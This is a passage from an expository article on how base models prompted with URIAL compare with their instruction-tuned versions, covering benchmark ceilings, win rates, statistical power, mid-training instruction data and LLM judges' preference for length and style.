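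The published repetition penalties differ. AI2's sample command for running Mistral-7B with URIAL on AlpacaEval uses a penalty of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.3, whereas Zhao and colleagues cite an AI2 script for MT-Bench with a penalty of 1.15. They also note that the original paper did not explicitly discuss these settings. In their main experiments, they applied the penalty to base models to prevent repetitive output. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to choose a penalty and report it, along with whether the tuned models also had one.

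### Giving both models the same prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 with the URIAL prompt, so the effect of the prompt can be separated from that of the tuning. The table gives first-turn scores.

| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Without URIAL | With URIAL | Effect of URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.52 | 6.99 | +0.47 |
| Tuned version | 7.92 | 7.58 | −0.34 |
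| Advantage of the tuned version | 1.40 | 0.59 | |

The base model's 6.52 comes from a different grading run than the 6.61 above. The tuned model's figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.08 without URIAL and 0.06 with it, so the drop is probably more than noise.

The usual comparison gives the URIAL prompt to the base model but not to its tuned version, and their scores differ by 0.93. When both models get the prompt, the difference falls to 0.59, but only because the prompt makes the tuned model worse.

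A developer choosing between a prompt and a tuned model should compare the models' scores under the prompt that suits each best, here 6.99 and 7.92. A researcher studying how tuning changes a model's response to identical input should compare scores within a column. That difference is 1.40 in one column and 0.59 in the other, so the measured effect of tuning depends on the prompt, and a paper that reports only one difference should specify which prompt each model received.

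On MT-Bench, URIAL's rules made little difference to the judge's scores. With the rules but no examples, the tuned model scored 7.80 instead of 7.92. The base model's first-turn score rose with the number of examples, whether or not the rules were in the prompt, so the examples accounted for most of its improvement. The rules may still have given the base models an advantage in the original study, where GPT-4 graded depth and engagement separately.

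When Zhao and colleagues put the example questions in the prompt without their answers, the tuned model's first-turn score fell to 4.29, while the base model's fell less, to 5.90. They read the tuned model's replies and found that it sometimes answered all the questions, including the examples, which suggests that the prompt confused it. URIAL's complete examples did not cause such a severe problem, but a prompt designed for a base model can still affect a tuned model's answers.

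### Instruction data in base models

The comparison assumes that a base model has not been trained to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues wrote that none of their three base models had been tuned with instruction or preference data. This is harder to assume for newer models, because many developers add a stage called mid-training near the end of pretraining, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

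*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and that its data often include text formatted as instructions. *Position* (2025), on the evaluation of base models for reasoning, counts mid-training as part of pretraining and calls a model "base" if it has had no post-training. By that definition, a base model may have been trained on millions of instructions with answers during pretraining or mid-training.

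Base models can now be trained on data that was once used for fine-tuning. AI2's OLMo models are clear examples because AI2 publishes their training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a special data mix used late in the base models' training. This mix includes 17.0 billion tokens of instruction data from FLAN, according to the breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues had used FLAN to fine-tune GPT-3 in 2022.

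The next generation went further. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the 100 billion tokens AI2 used for mid-training. FLAN supplies 5.0%, and Tulu 3 SFT, which AI2 made for tuning assistants, supplies 1.1%. Step-by-step reasoning generated by other models, including Gemini and QwQ, makes up several percent more.

The practice extends beyond AI2. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data at this stage, and *OctoThinker* (2025) calls it increasingly common. In *OctoThinker*'s experiments, including only 1% instruction data improved results after later reinforcement learning, but only after 150 to 200 training steps. Instruction data in a base model can therefore also affect how well post-training works.

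Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese video company Bilibili, provide the best evidence on the size of the effect in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They trained two 1.9-billion-parameter base models the same way, except that only one had instruction data in the final phase of pretraining.

| Test | Without instruction data | With instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six multiple-choice tests | 50.61 | 64.92 |
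| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.24 | 52.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.59 | 28.20 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.2 | 18.9 |

The model without instruction data scored about as well as Llama-2-7B on the six tests, and the model with it scored well above Llama-2-13B. The tests have fixed answers, so they do not measure how an LLM judge would grade the two models' replies. Still, instruction data alone can create a 14-point difference between two models that both count as "base". Li and colleagues add that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included such data, which makes other base models hard for outsiders to check.

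If a prompted base model of this kind scored level with its tuned version, that would not show that ordinary text had taught it to behave like an assistant, because some of that behaviour could have come from instruction data seen during pretraining. In the retest, the newer base models still trailed their tuned versions. If those base models had seen instruction data, the measured differences would understate what instruction data and post-training contribute together.

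The Index models would allow a cleaner test, since Bilibili has released both base models. A researcher could prompt each one with URIAL and compare the replies with those of Index-1.9B-Chat, the tuned version. AI2 has also released intermediate versions of OLMo 2, so a researcher could try the same prompt before and after mid-training.

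## Coarse scales, averages and ties

A benchmark can make two models look more alike than they are, even if its judge is unbiased. This depends largely on how the benchmark turns individual judgments into a score and how many judgments it collects.

### Grades near the top of the scale

On just-eval-instruct, where grades run from 1 to 5, every tuned model that Lin and colleagues tested averaged between 4.44 (Mistral-7B-Instruct) and 4.80 (GPT-4). These two models differ greatly in ability, but their averages differ by only 0.36 points, or 9% of the scale's range.

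A ceiling effect occurs when most answers already earn the top grade, so a better answer cannot score higher. Two clear explanations of how vaccines work would both earn 5 out of 5 for clarity, even if one also cleared up a common misunderstanding.

The effect is strongest for clarity. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.95, and both versions of GPT-4 averaged 4.99. Over 800 answers, an average of 4.95 means Llama-2-70B lost about 40 points in total, so at least about 95% of its answers earned a 5. For each version of GPT-4, the share was at least about 99%. Llama-2-70B and either version of GPT-4 therefore both earned a 5 on at least about 94% of the prompts, and the scores for those prompts can't be used to tell which answer was clearer.

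Comparing two models known to differ in quality gives a rough check on the scale. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored 1.05 points more than GPT-3.5, or 12% of the scale. On just-eval-instruct, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged only 0.04 points more, or 1% of the scale. The scale is only part of the reason, because the two tests use different prompts and MT-Bench also grades follow-ups. Still, if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score this close together on just-eval-instruct, a similar gap between a prompted base model and a tuned assistant is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

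MT-Bench has a higher ceiling, but scores in some categories still reach it. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, the tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B averaged 9.90 and 10.00 out of 10 on the humanities questions.

A ceiling shrinks differences but does not normally reverse them, so it cannot explain why Mistral-7B with URIAL scored higher than its tuned version. It does make the size of any gap near the top of the scale hard to interpret. Pairwise comparison avoids part of the problem, because a judge can prefer one of two answers that both deserve a 5.

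### What the average of six grades conceals

Llama-2-70B with URIAL came close to GPT-4 overall partly because one strength offset several weaknesses.

| Aspect | Llama-2-70B with URIAL | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.72 | 4.86 | −0.14 |
| Clarity | 4.95 | 4.99 | −0.04 |
| Factuality | 4.65 | 4.90 | −0.25 |
| Depth | 4.30 | 4.49 | −0.19 |
| Engagement | 4.85 | 4.61 | +0.24 |
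| Safety | 4.96 | 4.97 | −0.01 |
| Average | 4.738 | 4.803 | −0.065 |

The prompted base model trails on five of the six aspects, but its lead in engagement almost cancels its deficit in factuality. Without engagement, the averages are 4.716 and 4.842, and the gap roughly doubles, from 0.07 to 0.13.

An equal-weight average lets a more engaging tone fully offset less accurate content. Some users might accept that in a bedtime story, but few would in advice about medication. The average also gives safety, which has 200 prompts, the same weight as each aspect with 800.

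The choice of aspects matters much less when the same base model is compared with Llama-2-70B-chat, its official tuned version. The base model leads by 0.073 with engagement included and by 0.068 without it. Cancellation therefore helps to explain the base model's near-tie with GPT-4, but not its lead over Llama-2-70B-chat.

Averaging can also dilute a large difference. Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 0.71 points lower on safety than its RLHF version, a difference a developer would want to know about before releasing a chatbot. Because the overall score averages six aspects, this difference lowers it by only 0.12 points.

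Averaging across prompts can also hide differences. A factuality deficit of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were one grade worse, or that about 6% were badly wrong, scoring 1 instead of 5, while the rest were just as good. Lin and colleagues helpfully report each aspect separately, but readers would also need the distribution of grades to distinguish these cases.

### Win rates against a strong reference

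A win rate against a strong reference model has no such ceiling. Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, alongside MT-Bench. For some prompts, they took examples from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 instructions with answers written by a strong language model. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two base models.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
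|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92% | 2.99% |
| URIAL's three | 8.22% | 7.28% |
| One from SkillMix | 11.98% | 8.66% |
| Three from SkillMix | 12.50% | 11.56% |
| Ten from SkillMix | 14.86% | 15.11% |
| Fifty from SkillMix | 13.80% | 15.49% |

On MT-Bench's first turn, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about the same with three SkillMix examples as with URIAL's three, but on AlpacaEval 2.0 the SkillMix examples gave it a win rate about four points higher. The SkillMix prompt may not be better in general. The SkillMix answers reproduced in the paper came from GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0's reference model, so these examples may have led the base models to write more like it.

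URIAL raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's MT-Bench score by 0.47 points and almost tripled its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, but both improvements are about 5% of the full scale. The win rate almost tripled with such a small gain because it started close to zero, so this result does not show that AlpacaEval 2.0 is far more sensitive. The scales also measure different things, since an MT-Bench score is an average grade and a win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins.

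A strong reference can also create a floor, where weak models lose nearly every comparison. A long-context version of Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 5.19 on MT-Bench's first turn, well below the 6.52 of Mistral-7B-v0.2 without examples. But their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 1.81% and 2.92%, which would be about 15 and 24 wins in 805 comparisons if these were plain counts.

The formula for reward models from the first section shows why this happens. Suppose that a model's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its advantage in quality over the reference, and that two models differ in quality by 0.5. If the reference is as good as the weaker model, their win rates are 50% and 62%. If the reference is 3.5 better than the weaker model, their win rates are 2.9% and 4.7%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to less than 2. Random error also shrinks near zero, but not enough to compensate.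 With 805 prompts, the larger gap is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), while the smaller gap is less than twice its standard error.

A comparison between a base model and its tuned version is most sensitive when one of the two is the reference. The judge would then compare their answers directly, and the win rate would be near 50% if they were equally good.

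So far, AlpacaEval 2.0 results show little about the gap between prompted base models and their official tuned versions. In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues state that URIAL does worse than instruction fine-tuning on this benchmark too. However, the AlpacaEval 2.0 tables in both the early and the later version list only prompted base models, so they don't show how much worse it does.

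### When people see no difference

Lin and colleagues also asked people to compare replies to 100 prompts drawn at random from just-eval-instruct. For each prompt, annotators saw one reply from the base model with URIAL and one from its tuned version, and could choose either or call them the same.

| Base model | Preferred URIAL | Preferred the tuned version | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 8.9% | 71.1% |
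| Llama-2-70B | 16.5% | 8.4% | 75.1% |

Most of the verdicts were ties. Some of the tied replies may have been equally good, but others may have differed in ways that are easy to miss in a quick reading, such as a wrong date in a long list.

Among the remaining verdicts, annotators preferred URIAL about twice as often. To assess whether chance could explain this split, a sign test leaves out the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. The percentages are not whole numbers, so the number of judgments was not exactly 100, but 100 is a reasonable assumption for a rough calculation.

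For Mistral-7B, the split is then 20 to 9. A fair coin tossed 29 times gives a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.06). For Llama-2-70B, a split of 16 to 8 gives *p* ≈ 0.15, and rounding up to 17 to 8 gives 0.11. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. If several people judged each pair, there would be more verdicts, but those on the same two replies would not be independent.

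These results do not show that the models are equal. Annotators chose URIAL in 20 of the 29 decided comparisons, or 69%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from just under 50% to about 85%. The true preference for URIAL could be anywhere from almost even to more than five to one.

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose people really prefer one model in 60% of decided comparisons. With 29 decided comparisons, a sign test would reach significance only about 12% of the time. Raising this to 80% would require nearly 200 decided comparisons, or almost 700 prompts if 71% of verdicts are ties.

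To show that two models are practically equal, researchers must instead choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant before the test, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. For Llama-2-70B, annotators favoured URIAL by 8.1 percentage points overall, with an interval from roughly −2 to 18. With a limit of 10 points either way, this result would not establish practical equality, but it does make a large human preference for the tuned version unlikely.

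AI2's set of automatic comparisons is larger. Assuming the judge compared replies to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, Mistral-7B's lead of 2.7 percentage points on helpfulness gives *p* ≈ 0.3, while Llama-2-70B's lead of 12.8 points gives a *p* far below 0.001. GPT-4's preference for the prompted Llama-2-70B is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though it could come from something other than better content.

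Judges that must pick a winner also see pairs they cannot separate, but the score may not record these as ties. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 tuned models with those of a GPT-4 baseline, judging each pair once in each order. Because the two verdicts often contradicted each other, the researchers discarded 58.3% of the cases on AlpacaEval's prompts and 50.7% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with more technical prompts. They suggest that the two answers were sometimes too similar for an objective preference, and that in other cases the judge was effectively guessing.

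If contradictory verdicts stay in the score, they pull it towards 50%. Suppose the judge contradicts itself on 58 of 100 pairs, and the tested model wins 30 of the other 42 and loses 12, a win rate of 71%. Each contradictory pair adds one win and one loss, which lowers the overall win rate to 59%. Reporting contradictory verdicts separately would show readers both how strong the preference is and how often the judge's verdicts were consistent.

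### Confidence intervals and separability

A benchmark score depends on which prompts are in the test. Researchers often estimate the resulting uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of judgments at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After doing this many times, they take the middle 95% of the scores as a confidence interval.

The nine pairs in the MT-Bench retest have no published intervals of this kind, but we can estimate them roughly. Suppose a model's 80 first-turn grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible if many answers get a 9 and some get a 2 or 3. The standard error of its average is then 2.5 / √80, or 0.28. For the difference between two models it is about 0.40, so a 95% interval extends 0.77 points either way. The two leads for prompted base models, 0.24 and 0.18, fall well within this margin, as does Mixtral-8x22B's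 deficit of 0.50. The other six deficits, from 1.00 to 1.45, lie outside it.

This margin is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.08 that Zhao and colleagues found when they graded the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 three times. Their figure measures how much the score varies when the questions stay the same. Comparing the two models' grades question by question would probably narrow the margin, since hard questions tend to lower both models' grades.

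*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well whole benchmarks can tell models apart. It defines separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Its main comparison covers 20 leading models of early 2024, or 190 pairs.

| Benchmark | Prompts per model | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
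| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 87.4% | 166 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | over 10,000 | 85.8% | 163 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | about 800 | 83.2% | 158 |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 43 |

MT-Bench ranked the models in much the same order as Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers (a rank correlation of about 0.90), but its scores were so imprecise that they left more than three quarters of the model pairs unseparated. These figures include the follow-up questions, and a test that uses only the first turn has half as many answers.

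Arena-Hard-Auto, which Li and colleagues built, has more and harder prompts than MT-Bench and scores answers differently. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 in both orders and rates its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other. A heavy defeat therefore lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Harder prompts are only part of the reason for the better separation, since even 250 randomly chosen prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT reached a separability of 75.6% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

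Separability depends on the models as well as the benchmark. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports only 73.3% for AlpacaEval 2.0 and 80% for Arena-Hard. It also suggests comparing each answer with several reference answers, which might narrow the intervals. The measure is also strict, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test of the difference would be significant.

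Precise scores may still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer could confidently separate many models. When Li and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, separability was only slightly lower, at 83.7% rather than 87.4%. But agreement with the human ranking fell from 90.9% to 66.7%, on a measure that counts only confident verdicts and subtracts the contradictory ones.

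Newer work treats the loss of resolution as a general problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to distinguish reliably and had approached the highest level seen on the test. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error. For scores *s*₁ and *s*₅, expressed as fractions of the maximum, the standard error is

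√[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*].

Here *n* would normally be the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. This makes the estimated error much larger, because they treat a test with 805 items as if it had about 28. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks kept a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The count of 29 is therefore best read as a rough indication.

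Their distinction between saturation and stagnation is more useful for comparing base models and assistants. A benchmark has stagnated when it cannot separate the models even though their scores are not near the maximum. Clarity scores on just-eval-instruct look saturated. The two Llama-2-70B models nearly tied on MT-Bench, but better answers could have earned higher grades there, since the tuned Llama-3-70B scored well over a point higher on the same questions. So either the two Llama-2 models performed about equally well on those questions, or 80 questions were too few to show the difference.

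## The judge's preference for length and style

A confident, well-organised reply can look more accurate than it is. If this misleads the judge, in-context alignment will score higher than it should, because a prompt can show a base model what an assistant's answer looks like without teaching it new facts.

### A higher factuality grade from the same weights

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B wrote 87 words per reply and had an average score of 3.18 with three plain examples in its prompt. With the URIAL prompt, it wrote 200 words per reply and its average score was 4.33. GPT-4's grade for factuality rose from 3.56 to 4.16, although the model's weights, and so everything it had learned in pretraining, stayed the same.

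GPT-4 may have rated some responses as more accurate because of their style. It had no reference answer, and a numbered list that explains every point looks like the work of a well-informed assistant. Very short replies could also lose factuality points without containing errors. For example, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a refusal that made no factual claims.

But the replies may actually have been more accurate. A base model that continues a bare question as if it came from a web forum may write a guess or a joke. After three careful answers, it is more likely to write another careful one, which can draw on knowledge it already had. Lin and colleagues report that untuned models can answer fluently when the text merely opens with "Thank you for asking! The".

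Both explanations fit the grades. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change either the style or the facts of an answer while holding the other fixed. Several groups have done this with answers from tuned models.

### Answers with deliberate faults

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct. Others contained invented names or wrong numbers (minor errors), bad facts or advice (major errors), or the spelling and grammar mistakes of a language learner. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Each type of answer had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. The researchers edited any answer that lacked the intended fault.

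GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged the pairs in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which start at 1000. A lead of *D* points means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100. The table shows six of the 12 kinds.

| Answer | Words | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
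|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three minor errors | 100 | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 100 | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with about three minor errors 110 points above short answers with no errors, so it would choose the flawed answer about 65% of the time. The experts rated the two kinds equally. GPT-4 also rated answers with bad grammar below answers with major factual errors, and the experts strongly disagreed with that ranking.

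Among the long answers, GPT-4's ratings fell steadily as the factual errors became more numerous or more serious. But Wu and Aji read its explanations and found that it sometimes preferred a long answer to a short, correct one even after detecting major errors in the long one. Some of this preference came from the instructions, which listed level of detail among the qualities to assess.

When asked about accuracy alone, GPT-4 reversed the order, rating the short, correct answers 1158 and the long ones with several minor errors 993. On helpfulness, it still rated the long ones higher, 1248 to 1009. This supports Lin and colleagues' decision to grade factuality separately. But Wu and Aji sent a new request for each aspect, while GPT-4 graded all five aspects of a just-eval-instruct reply on one form, where an attractive reply could more easily raise every grade.

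Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, made similar changes to a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model's replies on Arena-Hard-Auto. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the replies and was told to keep every factual claim. To add factual errors, the researchers changed one important fact in each reply by hand, for instance from "always" to "never". GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies.

| Change made to every reply | Loss of score |
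|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every reply contained a serious error, and to about 15 if every reply were brief. The edits differ in size, since a wrong fact can leave the rest of a reply intact while sarcasm alters nearly every sentence. Shortening the replies may also have removed useful explanation, despite the instructions. Even so, 13% is a light penalty for getting an important fact wrong in every reply. The 63% penalty for brevity suggests that a base model copying short, plain examples would do badly with this judge even if its answers were correct.

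Feuer and colleagues also asked judges for verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, along with an overall preference. Across the models they tested, and averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Because the same judge gave both the style and overall verdicts, a good overall impression could have raised the style score as easily as the reverse. The edited replies are better evidence of what influenced the judges, because the researchers controlled what changed.

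### Comparing judged scores with checkable ones

If a judge overrates style, training that improves style should raise the judge's scores more than scores on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to check this. It combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. All 152,380 test items have reference answers.

The table shows three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

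| Training data and method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix, SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu-SFT-Mix, SFT and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat, SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, SFT and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

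DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's judged score on Arena-Hard-Auto, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The comparison between the two SFT models without DPO, in the first and third rows, is more troubling. The Tulu model did better on the checkable measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, but its judged score was less than a quarter of the Magpie model's. Feuer and colleagues describe the replies of one 8B model that the judge ranked above GPT-4 as verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

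SOS-Bench does not settle which score a user should care about. A test with fixed answers cannot measure whether an explanation is easy to follow, and Feuer and colleagues use world knowledge as a stand-in for honesty while conceding that honesty involves more. All their judge experiments used Arena-Hard-Auto, and they warn against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same bias. Still, the table shows that a judged score can rise a long way without a matching rise in knowledge.

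### Imitating ChatGPT's manner

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied weaker models that learned style from a stronger one, much as URIAL's examples copy ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.

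The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with short answers, scores fell after imitation training. LLaMA-13B dropped from 20 to 15 and the 7B model from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

Gudibande and colleagues measured what the training had changed by comparing each reply with ChatGPT's reply to the same prompt. The last column compares ChatGPT's reply with a second random ChatGPT reply, which gives a rough upper limit.

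| Measure | LLaMA | Imitation model | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Judging replies by their style can hide differences in accuracy. For example, ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have little reason to prefer either.

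Both kinds of judge were at least somewhat sensitive to ability. GPT-4's ratings rose with a larger base model but barely rose with more imitation data. Training on about 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT raised the 13B model's Natural Questions score to 27, so imitation can improve accuracy on a narrow task when the training data match it.

The parallel with URIAL is closest when the two models come from different developers. LLaMA had less knowledge than ChatGPT, and style hid the gap. The same thing could be happening when Llama-2-70B with URIAL comes within 0.01 points of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's own factuality grades, 4.65 and 4.83, are a hint of this. A base model and its tuned version share their pretraining, so their knowledge differs much less. In that comparison, style could instead hide differences in how reliably each model uses its knowledge.

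### How far length explains the scores

Length is the easiest part of style to measure, and the scores from Lin and colleagues allow a rough test of its effect. The base Llama-2-70B, prompted with URIAL, averaged 171 words per reply and scored 4.74, while the RLHF version averaged 258 words and scored 4.67. A preference for length would have helped the RLHF model, so it cannot explain why the prompted base model scored about as well. Llama-2-7B-chat also wrote longer replies than its prompted base model, averaging 247 words to the base model's 200.

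Length also cannot explain most of the prompt's effect on the score. Without rules or examples, Llama-2-70B's responses averaged 167 words and scored 3.33. Adding URIAL's rules and examples raised the average length by only four words but the score by 1.41 points.

For Mistral-7B, however, length could have contributed to the base model's lead, since the base model with URIAL wrote 186 words and the tuned version 155. Length probably affected the depth grade most. When Lin and colleagues went from three examples to eight, Mistral-7B's replies became 25 words shorter and its depth grade fell from 4.18 to 4.05. Llama-2-7B's replies became 21 words shorter and its depth grade fell from 3.88 to 3.68. Some of that decline is surely legitimate, because it is hard to cover a topic deeply in few words.

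### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's developers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), found the same problem on a larger scale in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible and compared the results with its normal replies. Changing that one sentence in the prompt moved the model across most of the leaderboard, from a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be detailed. The normal replies were the reference, so their win rate was 50% by definition.

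They corrected for this with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors contribute to the chance of winning. For model *m*, reference model *b* and instruction *x*, the estimated chance that the judge prefers *m* is

logistic[(*θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ) + *φ* · tanh(Δ*L* / *s*) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ) · *γ*ₓ],

where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), the function that reward models use to predict preferences.

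- **Model term, *θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ.** This is the general advantage of the tested model over the reference, whatever the instruction or the length.
- **Length term, *φ* · tanh(Δ*L* / *s*).** Δ*L* is the tested reply's length minus the reference reply's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length sways the verdict for this model.
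- **Instruction term, (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ) · *γ*ₓ.** Some instructions are harder for the reference model than others. *γ*ₓ describes the instruction, and the bracket describes how differently the two models respond to its difficulty.

Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0.1, *φ* is 0.8, and the tested reply is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The total is 0.31, which gives a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.3 and the chance drops to 43%, so the model looks worse than the reference instead of better. If the reply were two standard deviations longer, the length term would be 0.77, so doubling the extra length would add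 only 0.16.

After the correction, instructions about length changed the win rate much less. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. For a set of six models, the typical variation between concise, normal and detailed replies fell from about 25% of the win rate to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though this improvement is only suggestive because a bootstrap test gave *p* = 0.07.

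Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own method. They cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the reference and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a 25.9% win rate at equal length, compared with 3.7% before correction. A penalty that keeps *φ* small reduced the predicted rate to 12.2%, so the method only partly resists this manipulation.

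In comparisons between prompted base models and assistants, the adjustment can remove part of a real advantage, because it treats length as a distortion even when a longer reply contains more useful information. It also does not correct for greetings, lists or tone. Dubois and colleagues point out that other features can go into the same regression. Tests of URIAL could reasonably add terms for numbered lists and offers of further help, since its examples demonstrate both.

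### What happens when the examples do not match

If the judge rewarded only polish, almost any set of polished examples should raise a base model's score. Zhao and colleagues tested something close to this on MT-Bench by keeping URIAL's three example questions and changing the answers, or by removing the questions. The scores are for the first turn.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
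|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| URIAL's three answers, each under another question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions in the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions in other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone gave nearly the whole benefit. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 with only the answers and 6.99 with complete pairs, a difference far too small to matter over 80 questions. The base model therefore draws mostly on the answers in the examples, including their layout, tone and level of detail.

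Style also had to suit the question. In the same-category version, a coding question might be followed by the answer to a different coding question. The content was wrong but the form was plausible, and Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.24, about the same as without examples. With answers from other categories, a coding question might be followed by travel writing, and the score fell by 2.11 points to 4.13. Some of that fall may be due to content rather than style, because an answer from another category is also further off the subject.

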